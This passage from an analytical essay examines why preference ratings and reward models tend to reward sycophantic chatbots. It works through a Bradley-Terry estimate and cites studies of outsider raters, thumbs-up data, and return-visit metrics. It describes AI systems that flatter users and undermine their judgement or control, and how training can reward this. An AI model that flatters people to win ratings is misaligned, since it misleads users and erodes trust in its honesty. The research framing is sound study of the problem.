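The live-chat results allow a rough estimate of what a reward model would learn from such ratings. The reported uncertainty implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a difference of 0.46 is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of the other chatbot about 59% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on such comparisons would score the sycophantic chatbot about 0.37 higher. Collecting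 more comparisons would reduce the uncertainty in the 59%, from about three percentage points either way with 1,000 comparisons to 0.3 with 100,000, but would not remove the sycophantic chatbot's lead.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because comparisons between answers lose part of what people value. This claim is too strong, because it matters who makes the comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to judge answers to questions that other people had supposedly asked, and the participants chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. The Reddit users who condemned the behaviour in the disputes that Cheng and colleagues studied were also outsiders. Outsiders have their own biases, but less reason to favour an answer because it takes the user's side.

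Ratings from real users are consistent with the experimental results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or down, and identified those that could undermine users' judgement or control over their decisions. These received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer.

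OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could help if people come to regret bad advice, but its success would depend on how the company measured satisfaction. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who had received sycophantic replies were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions, so measuring satisfaction by return visits could reward the same behaviour as thumbs ratings.
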